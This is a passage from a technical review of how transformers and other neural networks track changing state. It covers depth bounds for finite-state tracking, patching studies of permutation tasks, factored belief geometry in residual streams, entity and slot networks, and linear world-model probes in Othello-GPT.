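Liu and colleagues prove that a number of layers proportional to $\log T$ is enough for any finite-state system over $T$ updates. Their version needs different weights for different lengths. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that a looped transformer can do it with one set of weights, repeating a block of layers more often for longer inputs. Without looping, they need

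$$4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$$

layers for $n$ inputs. That allows 64 inputs with 32 layers and 262,144 with 80. (The paper's introduction gives 107 for 32 layers, which leaves out the rounding.)

They then trained ordinary transformers with 6 to 24 layers on $A_5$, using 100 million sequences, and measured how far into a sequence the best model of each depth stayed at least 95% accurate. Doubling that length took 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in the formula. Widening the models helped far less, since doubling the width added only about seven inputs.

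These figures give a rough estimate of how much splitting saves. If one text interleaves four separate cup games of equal length, each game's chain is a quarter as long as the combined one. According to the fit, that should save almost ten layers, provided the model can pick out the swaps that belong to each game. Splitting could save much more width. In Liu and colleagues' construction, MLP width grows with the square of the number of states. Tracking four people in six rooms therefore takes about 1.7 million units with one combined label and 144 with separate entries, up to a constant factor.

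### What trained models do with rearrangements

To find out what trained transformers do, rather than what they could do, Li, Guo and Andreas generated a million sequences of 100 rearrangements, some with three objects and some with five. Each token was a complete rearrangement, and the model had to give the resulting order after every token. Most experiments started from Pythia-160M, a small language model pretrained on ordinary text. Others used GPT-2 models, larger models or random starting weights.

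They considered four methods: applying the rearrangements one at a time, handling the whole sequence at once in a fixed number of layers, using an associative scan, and computing the *parity* first and then using a scan for the rest. The parity of an order is whether producing it takes an odd or even number of swaps.

Activation patching can tell these methods apart because each moves information towards the end of the sequence at a different speed. Li, Guo and Andreas took two sequences that differed only in the first rearrangement. They ran the model on one and, at a chosen layer, replaced the vectors at the first $t$ positions with those from the other run. If the replacement no longer affects the final answer, everything the model needs has already moved beyond position $t$. With each layer, a step-by-step method would move this information one position further, while a scan would double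 the distance it has travelled.

The trained models fell into two groups, one matching the plain scan and the other the scan with parity. Both groups showed the doubling pattern. Neither showed any sign of step-by-step tracking, which couldn't have covered 100 updates in these models. They also showed no sign of the all-at-once method, even with three objects, where a fixed number of layers would have been enough for it.

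The probe results were consistent with the patching results. In both groups, the share of states that a linear probe could decode from the vectors grew roughly exponentially with depth. In the parity group, a probe could also decode the parity from early layers, well before the order itself. Patching in the middle layers of these models produced answers with the wrong parity. Some of their early attention heads attended almost only to odd rearrangements. The clearest such head did so at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, while no head in the plain-scan models did so at more than 6%.

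The parity models trained on three objects had a state made of parts. Their vectors for the six orders formed a triangular prism, with parity along one direction and three clusters of two orders each in a plane at right angles to it. The parts were separate directions in one vector, but they didn't correspond to objects, and the grouping of orders into clusters varied from model to model. A parity model trained on five objects was a little closer to having a component for an entity. Apart from parity, its vectors formed four clusters according to the position of a single item, with two of the five positions sharing a cluster. Three directions did not capture the rest of the order.

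Which method a model learned depended mostly on its architecture and starting weights, and hardly at all on its size. GPT-2 models split about evenly, and sometimes only the order of the training data made the difference. Pythia models tended to learn the plain scan after pretraining on text and the parity method when they started from random weights. Li, Guo and Andreas could also steer the outcome:

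- Models that first learned to predict parity alone went on to use the parity method, including pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the plain scan.
- Models that first learned to predict the next token in artificial documents with topics always learned the plain scan. Random documents had no such effect.
- Starting with short sequences made no clear difference. Two of five GPT-2 models learned the plain scan and three learned the parity method.

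Plain-scan models learned faster than parity models and were generally more accurate on longer sequences. Parity models learned the parity for all 100 steps before they learned the order, and on long sequences they still got the parity right after they began getting the order wrong.

Li, Guo and Andreas say that their patterns are necessary signs of each method but don't prove that a model uses it. The experiments also leave open whether language models do anything similar with events described in prose. But they make it hard to argue that a transformer that tracks state must be updating a record as it reads.

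### Possible in theory, hard to learn

Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on 19 finite-state systems with sequences of length 100. For every system, including those with five objects, the best of 20 attempts got above 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same length, but training was unstable. The solutions were also brittle. A model that had learned parity from sequences with about as many ones as zeros became less accurate when the proportion changed, apparently because it was counting the ones and had seen few examples of the unusual counts.

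Results were less encouraging in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026), where a transformer learned counters modulo 2 and 6 only up to the training length. With three shuffled objects, it fitted the training sequences but didn't generalize to new ones. The amount of data probably explains much of the difference. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) measured how many examples various networks need to learn addition modulo $m$. With $m=5$, sequences of up to 20 numbers and the correct running total at every step, a transformer needed about 2 million examples, while an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, needed 80 examples. The transformer needed 1,700 when it could write out the running totals after reading the numbers.

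The number of states also had a large effect. For sequences of up to five numbers with a running total at each step, the transformer needed 1,700 examples when there were ten possible totals and 8 million when there were a hundred. Two people on separate circles of ten rooms also have a hundred joint states. Ebrahimi and colleagues didn't test that case, and tracking two small counters is a different problem from tracking one large one. Still, the figures suggest that a model that fails to separate its entities will need far more data.

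They also tested whether training on one length helps with others. They added up the examples needed to train a separate model for each length and divided the total by the number needed to train one model on all lengths. A ratio well above 1 means that the model uses a shared method across lengths. The recurrent networks reached such ratios when trained in a suitable format, but the transformers never did. The ratio was 0.28 for transformers that wrote out their steps, so learning the lengths together took more data than learning them separately.

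The kind of update matters in training much as it does in theory. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* includes StateBench, a test that uses the same sequences of assignments with four kinds of update: writing once, overwriting, adding to a variable, and a mixture of overwriting and swapping. Transformers with 275 million parameters, trained on up to 256 assignments, learned to write once and to overwrite at those lengths, but did not fully learn the swaps at any length. Beyond 256 assignments, their accuracy fell even on the easiest kind of update, either immediately or after about ten times the training length, depending on how the model encoded positions. Recurrent models stayed accurate up to 64,000 assignments on everything except the swaps.

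Most of the models that succeeded with swaps were trained with the correct state shown after every step. When Liu and colleagues hid more and more of those states, their transformers stopped learning good solutions for five objects, while the LSTM stayed accurate. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), transformers also needed the state at nearly every step to learn variable swaps from Python sessions. Ordinary stories seldom provide this information; the sentence after "Mary went to the garden" rarely says where everyone else is.

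## Do small transformers learn separate parts by themselves?

Language models are ordinarily trained only to predict the next token and are never shown the state, so any record of it has to form as a by-product. To test whether one forms, researchers generate text from a hidden process they know exactly, train a small transformer on it, and compare its activations with the beliefs of an ideal observer.

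### One hidden process

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method. Its main example was *Mess3*, a hidden Markov model with three hidden states and three tokens, in which each token gives noisy evidence about the current state. A belief over three states can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each new token moves the point, and plotting the beliefs after every possible sequence of tokens gives a fractal.

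They recorded the vector $a$ of 64 activations in the final layer's residual stream after each text, then used linear regression to find the matrix $W$ and offset $c$ that bring $Wa+c$ as close as possible to the correct belief. The plotted values of $Wa+c$ looked like the fractal. Several controls made it unlikely that this pattern was an artifact. It sharpened gradually over training, and a map fitted on 20% of the data worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the texts, the regression mapped every point to the middle of the triangle.

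With Mess3, a model that represented only its next-token predictions would produce much the same picture. Shai and colleagues therefore added a process that emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was, but the observer has to remember the first bit to predict the third. Distances between the model's representations matched distances between the beliefs ($R^2=0.95$, where 1 is a perfect match) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions ($R^2=0.31$). The regression could recover these beliefs only from the activations of all layers together, not from any single layer.

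It is less clear how closely the activations approach the ideal beliefs. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2026) trained 16 small transformers on Mess3 for 10 million steps, and the regression error fell smoothly along with the prediction error. In one model trained for 100 million steps, the regression error later started rising and then seemed to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that such a model settles on a representation near the ideal one because a finite transformer can't compute the exact beliefs. *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues) found intermediate representations whose fractals resemble but differ from the ideal ones, and linked the difference to constraints on how a transformer can update beliefs.

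The 2024 paper also inferred that a model with the lowest possible error needs about as many dimensions as the smallest generator of its text has states. Natural language would require far more dimensions than any residual stream has, so the paper expected some form of compression. Separate components are one way to compress.

### Five processes behind one token

Shai and colleagues presented their test of this idea, which they call the *factored world hypothesis*, at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The hypothesis is that transformers have an inductive bias (a built-in tendency) towards the factored representation, with its orthogonal subspaces, even when the joint one would predict better.

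Their generator runs five independent processes side by side. Three are Mess3 processes, which emit one of three symbols at each step. The other two are *Bloch Walks*, the processes that a single quantum bit can simulate, and they emit one of four. The generator merges the five symbols $z_1,\dots,z_5$ into a single number:

$$x = z_1 + 3z_2 + 9z_3 + 27z_4 + 108z_5.$$

This gives $3^3\times 4^2=432$ tokens, and a marker for the start of a sequence makes 433. For example, the symbols 2, 0, 1, 3, 2 become token 308. If the first process had emitted 0 instead, the token would have been 306. The input doesn't show that these two tokens share four of their five symbols, because they are unrelated entries in the model's vocabulary.

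For these five processes, the joint representation takes 242 dimensions and the factored one takes 10, two for each process. The main model was a transformer with four layers and a 120-dimensional residual stream, trained on sequences of eight tokens. That stream can't hold all 242 dimensions, so a low count in this model alone would be weak evidence of a preference for factoring. Shai and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a width of 480.

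### Four measurements

They first fitted a linear regression from the activations to the beliefs about all five processes. It accurately recovered the beliefs about each process, including the shape of the fractal they form, and the errors shrank as the model's predictions improved. This check was necessary, but it doesn't show which of the two representations the model uses. Each component's belief is a linear function of the joint table, so the regression would also succeed on a joint representation.

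Counting dimensions does distinguish the factored representation from the joint one. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the direction in which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. Shai and colleagues counted how many directions it takes to cover 95% of the variance. The factored representation should need 10, and the joint one about 135, since many of its 242 dimensions vary very little. An untrained model needed about 100. Over training, the number dropped below 10, rose again and settled at 11.

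Eleven dimensions could still hold five beliefs mixed together. To find each component's own directions, Shai and colleagues used a *vary-one* procedure. They fixed the symbols of four processes, ran the model on many sequences of the fifth, and subtracted the average activation. Since the processes are independent, the remaining variation comes from the fifth process alone. They repeated this for many choices of the fixed symbols and applied PCA to the pooled results.

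If the five components share no directions, their separate dimensions should add up to the dimension of all the vary-one data together. In the trained model, the separate dimensions added up to 14 and the combined data had 12, so the components overlapped a little. The Bloch Walks probably account for most of the excess over 10, since they take up as many as four dimensions each. In the untrained model, each component alone took up about as many dimensions as all five together.

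Shai and colleagues treat matching totals as a sign of right angles, but such totals rule out only shared directions. Two lines that meet at 10 degrees also span two dimensions. Their other test measures the angles themselves. For two subspaces of dimension $d$, it computes

$$\text{overlap}=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\cos^2\theta_i,$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the *principal angles*, which describe how the subspaces are tilted towards each other. Orthogonal subspaces score 0, identical ones 1, and two lines at 45 degrees 0.5. Training sharply reduced the overlap for all ten pairs of components, though only in the two main directions of each. Those two directions were enough to recover most of the component's belief geometry. The result isn't just a consequence of there being plenty of room in 120 dimensions, because the same components overlapped substantially before training.

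A transformer begins to separate the symbols before its first layer, in the *embedding matrix* where it looks up a vector for each token. After training, only about 12 directions in this matrix still mattered, which is the number that separate symbols would require. Three symbols form a triangle, which takes two dimensions, and four form a tetrahedron, which takes three. Three of the five processes have three symbols and two have four, so they need $3\times2+2\times3=12$ dimensions. The vectors for tokens 306 and 308 would then have four pieces in common and differ in the fifth. At this point the model has separated the symbols of the current step but has not yet formed beliefs, which also depend on earlier tokens.

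The way a transformer produces its predictions makes this layout convenient. When the processes are independent, the probability of a merged token is the product of five probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log P(x)=\log p_1(z_1)+\dots+\log p_5(z_5).$$

A transformer's last step adds up the contributions to each token's score and exponentiates the total, which turns sums into products. Five components can therefore produce the correct joint prediction by each adding to the scores, without any step that multiplies beliefs together.

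### Dependent processes and noisy tokens

The split should also hold when processes depend on each other through visible symbols, like the doorbell from which John, and the reader, learn that Mary is home. Shai and colleagues tested this by arranging the five processes in a chain. The symbol from one process selected the parameters of the next, so the second Mess3 process, for instance, had three versions. The regression again recovered all five beliefs, and the number of dimensions fell to 10. The vary-one procedure doesn't work here, because changing one process also changes how the later ones behave, so there is less evidence for the split in the chain than for independent processes.

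The noisy-channel experiment is a harder test because the factored representation now loses information. With probability $\varepsilon$, the generator replaced the whole token with a random different one, which makes the components dependent, as a small example shows. Suppose Mary and John are each independently equally likely to be in the kitchen or the garden. A witness who names one of the four combinations at random half the time, and the correct one otherwise, reports that both are in the kitchen. The probability that both are in the kitchen is then 5/8, and each other combination has probability 1/8, so each person is in the kitchen with probability 3/4. If the reader then learns that John is in the garden, the report must have been random, and the probability that Mary is in the kitchen should drop to 1/2, whereas a reader with separate beliefs about each person would leave it at 3/4.

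Shai and colleagues trained models at eight noise levels, from none to $\varepsilon=0.5$. At every level, the activations first collapsed to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps. With noise of up to 0.05, they stayed near 10. From 0.1 upwards, they slowly spread into more dimensions, and the models' predictions improved. Even at 0.5, the final distribution of variance looked more like the factored prediction than the joint one.

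They conclude that the factored solution acts as an attractor, which models find quickly and leave only under pressure from the training objective. The early collapse may have a more ordinary explanation. If most of a model's predictive accuracy comes from the separate beliefs, and the correlations add a smaller correction, gradient descent would learn the separate beliefs first, with or without a special tendency to factor. Training on a process where the correlations improve prediction more than the separate beliefs do would distinguish these explanations. The noise results are also counts of dimensions, which don't by themselves show that each of the five components has its own two of the ten dimensions found at high noise.

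### Wider models, longer texts and recurrent networks

The transformer with a width of 480 had ample room for all 242 dimensions but used about as few as the smaller transformer did. This is the best evidence that lack of space isn't the only reason the models factor. Sequences of 33 and 101 tokens gave similar results to sequences of eight.

Recurrent networks factored less cleanly. In a simple recurrent network (RNN) of width 32, 10 dimensions covered about 95% of the variance, as in the transformers. At width 64, still too small for the joint representation, the RNN needed about 16. An LSTM of width 32 behaved roughly like a simple RNN of twice the width. With 256 units, enough for the joint representation, the RNN was again much closer to the factored prediction. Linear regression recovered all five beliefs in every case. Recurrent networks therefore also have some tendency to factor,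 and Shai and colleagues leave open why it is sharper in transformers.

Keeping beliefs separate over many updates may also depend on how much of a network training can change. *Factorization Regret mediates compositional generalization in latent space* (2026) compares a fully trained recurrent network with one in which training adjusts only the input and output connections. Both had to accumulate evidence about hidden variables. After one observation, beliefs about the variables were separate in both networks. By the last observation, those beliefs had become entangled in the partly trained network but not in the fully trained one.

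### Every process moves at every step

The transformer experiments contain no asynchronous updates. All five processes advance with every token, and every token gives new evidence about all of them. In a story about Mary and John, a sentence about Mary should leave John's component unchanged, but no token in these experiments leaves any component unchanged.

The task also required little memory. If an observer of one of the Mess3 processes stopped receiving symbols, the belief would drift back towards one third for each state, keeping 55% of its deviation at each step and only about 5% after five steps. Old evidence fades just as fast in longer sequences. In a story, however, information about John's location doesn't fade, and his last mention may be fifty sentences back. A model could leave that information at the old position and retrieve it when needed. This is much less useful when each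 merged token carries information about every process, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether a model would use separate directions or separate positions for a story.

Another restriction, which Shai and colleagues state themselves, is that each component's belief corresponds one-to-one with the probabilities of its next symbol. For the Mess3 processes with their settings, the relation is a straight line:

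$$p(\text{next symbol is }0)=0.26+0.22\,b_1,$$

where $b_1$ is the probability of the first hidden state. Anything that represents the prediction also represents the belief. The experiments show that the models separate information about the five processes, but this information could be five predictions about the next step rather than five records of a hidden situation. The two-random-bits process from 2024 would separate these possibilities if it served as one of the components. Stories need records of this sort, because John can be in the hallway for a long time without affecting the next word.

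Shai and colleagues also did not intervene on the activations. Their vary-one procedure changes the model's inputs and measures the resulting activations. They take the early split in the embedding matrix as a hint that later layers use the separate subspaces. An intervention could check this by moving the activations within the first component's plane. If the model uses that component independently, its predictions for the first symbol should change while those for the other four stay the same. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) explains that observation alone can't replace such a test, because two representations can look the same in every observation and still respond differently to an intervention.

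### Follow-ups in 2026

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a three-layer transformer on the same mixture of five processes with different parameters and looked for the components without using the correct beliefs. To do this, Levinson used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, and grouped directions that lay in similar subspaces. Each of the five processes matched a different group, but the fit varied, with $R^2$ from 0.31 to 0.89 (average 0.61).

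Levinson also reports that the components were entangled. The principal directions that best showed one process also separated the symbols of at least one other process. In one case, three principal directions showed the triangle of one Mess3 process and almost perfectly separated the symbols of another.

This may not contradict the orthogonal subspaces that Shai and colleagues found, because PCA can return directions that mix two orthogonal planes when the planes carry about the same amount of variance. The vary-one procedure avoids this problem by isolating one process at a time. Applying it to Levinson's model would show whether the components share directions.

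The same search in Gemma-2-9B, a pretrained language model from Google, found 13 groups of directions with the right kind of shape. In five of them, the position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single direction did. None of three randomly assembled groups passed that test. Pushing the activations towards a corner of the shape gave weaker evidence, since the best group scored 0.42 and one of the random groups scored 0.36. The best group seemed to distinguish first-person from third-person text, but Levinson had no correct beliefs to compare it with.

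Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, avoided that difficulty by adding a hidden variable to otherwise fairly normal text. Gemma-2-2B wrote the text while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions, arranged in a ring. Each direction stayed active for about 20 tokens on average before switching to a neighbor. A new transformer with 110 million parameters was then trained only on this text. Linear regression on its activations predicted the ideal observer's beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.49, and the readout picked the correct direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer.

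A control model trained on text in which the variable jumped to any of the other seven directions, instead of to a neighbor, still scored 0.41 on the original text. Most of the readable belief therefore came from recognizing the traces of each direction in the words, and knowing the order of the ring added about 0.08. Jerpelea's variable is closer to a component of a story than the merged processes are, because it usually keeps its value from one token to the next and shares the text with everything else that language expresses. But the experiment had only one such variable, so it can't show whether a model would represent two of them separately.

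### The fractured entangled representation hypothesis

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) hypothesize, by contrast, that conventional training tends to produce representations that are *fractured*, meaning that several disconnected mechanisms do the job of one, and *entangled*, meaning that things that should be independent affect each other. The ideal is a *unified factored representation*, with one mechanism for each ability and no interference between them.

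Their evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and returning its color. One network, which draws a symmetrical skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked pictures they liked and an evolutionary algorithm varied the networks that drew them. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network with the same architecture to copy the skull, using gradient descent from random weights. Its picture looks identical to the original.

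The networks differ greatly inside. Their inputs are positions in a picture, so each neuron's responses to all the positions also form a picture. These pictures are symmetrical from the early layers on in the evolved network, but only at the output in the trained one. Changing one weight in the evolved network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changing one in the trained copy distorts the picture.

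Kumar and colleagues also tested other sets of directions, because the trained network could be orderly in one of those, just as Mary's location need not be stored in a single neuron. They tried directions from PCA and changed many weights at once in random combinations. The trained network still looked disordered, and the evolved one still varied in meaningful ways.

They attribute the difference mainly to the order of learning. The skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like skulls, so later changes built on that symmetry. Earlier work they cite supports this. When researchers used the evolutionary algorithm to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets, the networks became much more bloated than the originals.

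Kumar and colleagues have weaker evidence about language models. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. Kumar and colleagues point out that better training coverage could have hidden the fracture without repairing it. That is possible, but it means that correct answers can't count against their hypothesis, so settling the question would require examining the model's internals.

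Shai and colleagues cite this work and present their own results as a reason for optimism. The training data could explain much of the disagreement. The skull network had to reproduce only one picture, so it could get every pixel right without using the symmetry. In Shai and colleagues' data, 432 tokens allow about $10^{21}$ sequences of length eight, which is too many to learn one by one, but a separate rule for each process covers all of them. Kumar and colleagues consider it possible that training on many skulls would lead to a unified representation, though they didn't try it.

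Shai and colleagues measured how the activations are arranged, while Kumar and colleagues were more concerned with the mechanisms that produce them. A network could have a factored state but a fractured update rule. For example, it could keep Mary and John in separate subspaces but use different neurons to move Mary depending on whether John is in the hallway or the kitchen. The shared pieces in the embedding matrix suggest that the merged-token models avoid this problem at their first step, but don't show how the later layers update the beliefs. Changing individual weights in those layers, as Kumar and colleagues did with the skull, would show whether the predictions for one process can change without changing those for the other four.

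## Must separate parts be built into the network?

The transformers in Shai and colleagues' experiments learned to separate five processes, but no process stayed the same while another changed. A designer can build a network to update one entity without changing the others by giving each entity its own memory cell, with a gate that stays shut when a sentence doesn't concern that entity. Networks with this design slightly predate the transformer.

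### A memory cell for each entity

Henaff, Weston and colleagues (2017), in *Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks*, divided a recurrent network's memory into cells, typically between 5 and 20. Each cell $j$ has a key $w_j$, which can stand for an entity and doesn't change after training, and contents $h_j$, which change as the network reads. The network turns each sentence into a vector $s_t$ and then updates all the cells in parallel:

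$$g_j=\sigma(s_t^\top h_j+s_t^\top w_j)$$

$$\tilde h_j=\varphi(Uh_j+Vw_j+Ws_t)$$

$$h_j\leftarrow\frac{h_j+g_j\tilde h_j}{\lVert h_j+g_j\tilde h_j\rVert}$$

$\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the gate $g_j$ sets how much of the new material $\tilde h_j$ enters the cell. $\varphi$ is the identity or a simple nonlinearity. All cells share the matrices $U$, $V$ and $W$, so a rule the network learns for moving Mary also works for John.

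The gate adds two match scores. The sentence can match the cell's key, because it mentions the entity, or it can match something the cell already contains. Henaff and colleagues use an example with two sentences and two cells to explain why both are useful.

| Sentence | Mary's cell | The ball's cell |
|---|---|---|
| Mary picked up the ball. | opens (key matches); now contains "ball" | opens (key matches); now contains "Mary" |
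| Mary went to the garden. | opens (key matches); now also contains "garden" | opens (contents match "Mary"); now also contains "garden" |

The second sentence doesn't mention the ball, and the cells never exchange information, yet the ball's location still changes. A well-trained network should behave this way, but the equations don't guarantee it. The gate is 98% open when the two matches add up to 4, half open when they add up to 0, and 2% open when they add up to −4. A sentence that has nothing in common with John's cell would therefore disturb it, unless training has made the sum clearly negative. The network also has to learn to overwrite, because adding "garden" to a cell that contains "kitchen" gives a mixture of the two, and dividing by the length shifts this mixture only gradually towards newer material. To replace the old room at once, $U$ has to subtract it.

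A test with two agents on a 10 × 10 grid comes close to pure asynchronous updating. At each step, one randomly chosen agent turned or walked forward a few squares, and the network then had to give both agents' positions at the end. The table shows the share of wrong answers for the best of five training runs.

| Steps | Entity network | LSTM | Memory network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
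| 20 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| 40 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.90 |

The memory network stores the sentences and searches them when a question is asked, which works badly when the answer depends on nearly all of them. An entity network trained on at most 20 steps made no errors at 40 steps and got 8% wrong at 80. It feeds its updated cells into the next update, so the number of layers doesn't limit how many updates it can follow.

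It was also the first network to solve all twenty of Weston and colleagues' story tasks, with a task counted as solved at 5% error or less. With 10,000 training examples per task, its average error was 0.5%, against 2.8% for the best earlier network. With 1,000 examples, it failed 15 of the 20 tasks and its average error was 29.6%, about twice the memory network's 13.9%. Keeping a state worked better only when the network had enough data to learn how to do it.

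Henaff and colleagues interpreted the cells' contents by tying each key to a word and finding which word the contents most resembled. After a twelve-sentence story, the closest word was the correct room for all four people and both objects. The cells for the rooms contained nothing useful, probably because the task had no questions about who was in a room.

The design did less well on real text. On a test with excerpts from children's books, where the network had to fill in a missing name, the full version got 48% right and a stripped-down version got 62%. The stripped-down version had no $U$, no $V$ and no division by the length, so its cells did little more than add up the sentences that matched them.

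### From cells to slots

Later designs made the parts compete for the input. *Recurrent independent mechanisms* (2019) use several small recurrent networks. At each step, only the networks that best match the input update their states, and the rest keep theirs. In *Slot Attention* (2020), a fixed number of vectors, called slots, compete for each location in an image, so each slot tends to end up representing one object.

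Training these slots usually involves reconstructing the image. In *GOLeWM*, Donninelli and Panizon (2026) trained slots without reconstruction, by predicting how they change when an agent acts. A second branch of the network merges the slots into one vector for the whole scene and predicts that too. In one of the four test environments, a pusher has to move a T-shaped block into a target position. Donninelli and Panizon trained linear probes on each slot and reported the correlation between the probes' readings and the true values.

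| Read from | Pusher position | Block position | Block angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher slot | 0.999 | 0.873 | 0.526 |
| Block slot | 0.688 | 0.999 | 0.934 |
| Background slot | 0.676 | 0.884 | 0.397 |
| Whole-scene vector | 0.983 | 0.992 | 0.850 |

Each object's position is easiest to read from its own slot, but slots can also contain information about other objects. Donninelli and Panizon note that the pusher slot also encodes the block's position. This could partly reflect correlation, since a pusher is usually near the block it is pushing. The background slot barely varies, yet it predicts the block's position just as well.

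The network doesn't force a resting object's slot to stay constant, either. At every step, the predictor lets all the slots exchange information and then adds a change to each one, so it has to learn to add zero for an object at rest.

Planning with the slots succeeded in 92.9% of trials on average, compared with 83.1% for planning with the same network's whole-scene vector and 79.8% for LeWorldModel, an earlier network without slots. Slots alone don't explain the difference, because success also depended on how they were trained. When Donninelli and Panizon trained the same kind of slots by reconstruction, success fell to 82.3%. Removing whole-scene prediction from training lowered success on the block task from 98% to 56%, though they tested this in only one training run.

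### Objects in a network without slots

*Next State Prediction Gives Rise to Entangled, Yet Compositional Representations of Objects* (Saanum, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2024) tested whether networks could learn separate object representations without slots. It used five sets of videos. Three were simple and showed cubes on a grid, three bodies under gravity, and four flat shapes that moved, turned and changed size. The other two showed realistic simulated collisions, and in one of these the number and kind of objects varied between videos.

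Their main network, without slots, encoded each frame as one vector and predicted the vector of the next frame. Training moved the prediction closer to the actual next vector and further from those of other frames. For comparison, they trained a slotted network with the same objective. They scored predictions several steps ahead by checking whether each was closer to the correct final frame than to the final frames of 999 other test videos. The network without slots matched the slotted one on all five sets and sometimes beat it.

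They measured separability with pairs of frames in which only one object had changed. They trained a linear classifier to identify that object from the absolute difference between the two frames' vectors, taken neuron by neuron. With the most training data, the classifier was right almost every time for the cubes and the three bodies, and about 70% of the time on the harder sets. Scores were only slightly above chance for an untrained network and for one that learned from single frames by matching each frame to an altered copy of itself. Learning to predict the next state made the objects separable, presumably because motion reveals each object as a unit.

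A network can represent two objects separably even if they share neurons. Suppose moving one object changes neuron 1 a lot and neuron 2 a little, while moving another does the reverse. A classifier can tell the two objects apart perfectly, although both use both neurons. Saanum and colleagues found this sort of overlap in all their networks without slots, and they call the representations entangled.

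Some of the overlap between neurons could hide a cleaner split between directions, because the measure compares only absolute differences in activation. If one object changes the activations along $(1,1)$ and another along $(1,-1)$, the two directions are at right angles, and neither object affects the reading of the other. But the absolute differences are $(1,1)$ in both cases, so this measure would treat the objects as identical. Shai and colleagues' comparison of subspaces doesn't depend on the choice of axes and would find them fully separate.

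Saanum and colleagues hypothesize that overlap could let a network apply what it has learned about one object to another, though they didn't test this separately. In the network without slots, pushing the red cube along an axis changed the vector in much the same way as pushing the blue cube along it. This pattern was weaker in the slotted network because each object had its own part of the vector. Slotted networks can also transfer learning between objects by sharing the update rule, as the entity network does with its three matrices.

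### A board in 192 directions

The best-known evidence that a transformer can form separate components comes from Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the same color, and the trapped discs then change color. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "D3, E3", with no information about the board or the rules. The model learned to predict legal moves, and nonlinear probes could read the state of the board from its activations, though linear probes did badly.

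The linear probes failed because they were trained on the wrong labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained one linear probe per square to distinguish "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means a piece belonging to the player whose turn it is. Accuracy rose from about 75% with black and white labels to more than 99%. Three labels for each of 64 squares require 192 directions, which fit in the network's 512-dimensional residual stream. A joint representation would need room for up to $3^{64}$ boards, so this network had to split the board. Unlike Shai and colleagues' wider transformer, it therefore gives no evidence that networks tend to split the state even when a joint representation would fit.

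Under the new labels, a black disc that sits untouched for twenty moves still switches between "mine" and "yours" with every move. The squares have separate components, but of the squares a move leaves unchanged, only the empty ones keep the same value. Relabeling the discs takes a transformer less extra computation than it might seem, because it computes a new vector at each position anyway. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attended only to the current player's moves and others that attended only to the opponent's.

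To test whether the network used these directions, the researchers added a square's "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the residual stream and compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Without an edit, the predictions had an average of 2.7 errors against the altered board, counting both missing and illegal moves. The average fell to 0.10 after edits that changed a disc's color and to 0.02 after edits that erased a disc. This drop supports the claim that the network uses the directions. It also supports their independence, because the count covers the whole board and would have been higher if the edits had disturbed many moves that depended on other squares.

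Several edits can be combined. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, altered several squares at once by adding up the changes, with the strength of each edit tuned for each test case, and errors stayed near zero. They also found that the 192 directions have a common structure. Give each square a vector $r_s$ and each label a vector $f_c$, and write the board as

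$$B=\sum_s r_s f_{y(s)}^\top,$$

where $y(s)$ is the label of square $s$. A probe built this way reads the board with 99% accuracy using 52 dimensions for squares and two for labels, and 58% as many parameters as the separate probes. About 60% of each square's nearest neighbors in this space are its actual neighbors on the board. So the network's directions for "mine" on different squares have something in common, which a list of 192 unrelated directions would miss. Lee and colleagues are careful not to claim that the network itself works with squares and labels in this form.

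### Many local rules

A network that represents the board clearly in its activations may still compute it by a messy procedure. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that earlier researchers had found in an early layer. If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". That is often right but wrong if D4 is empty, so other parts of the network have to correct it.

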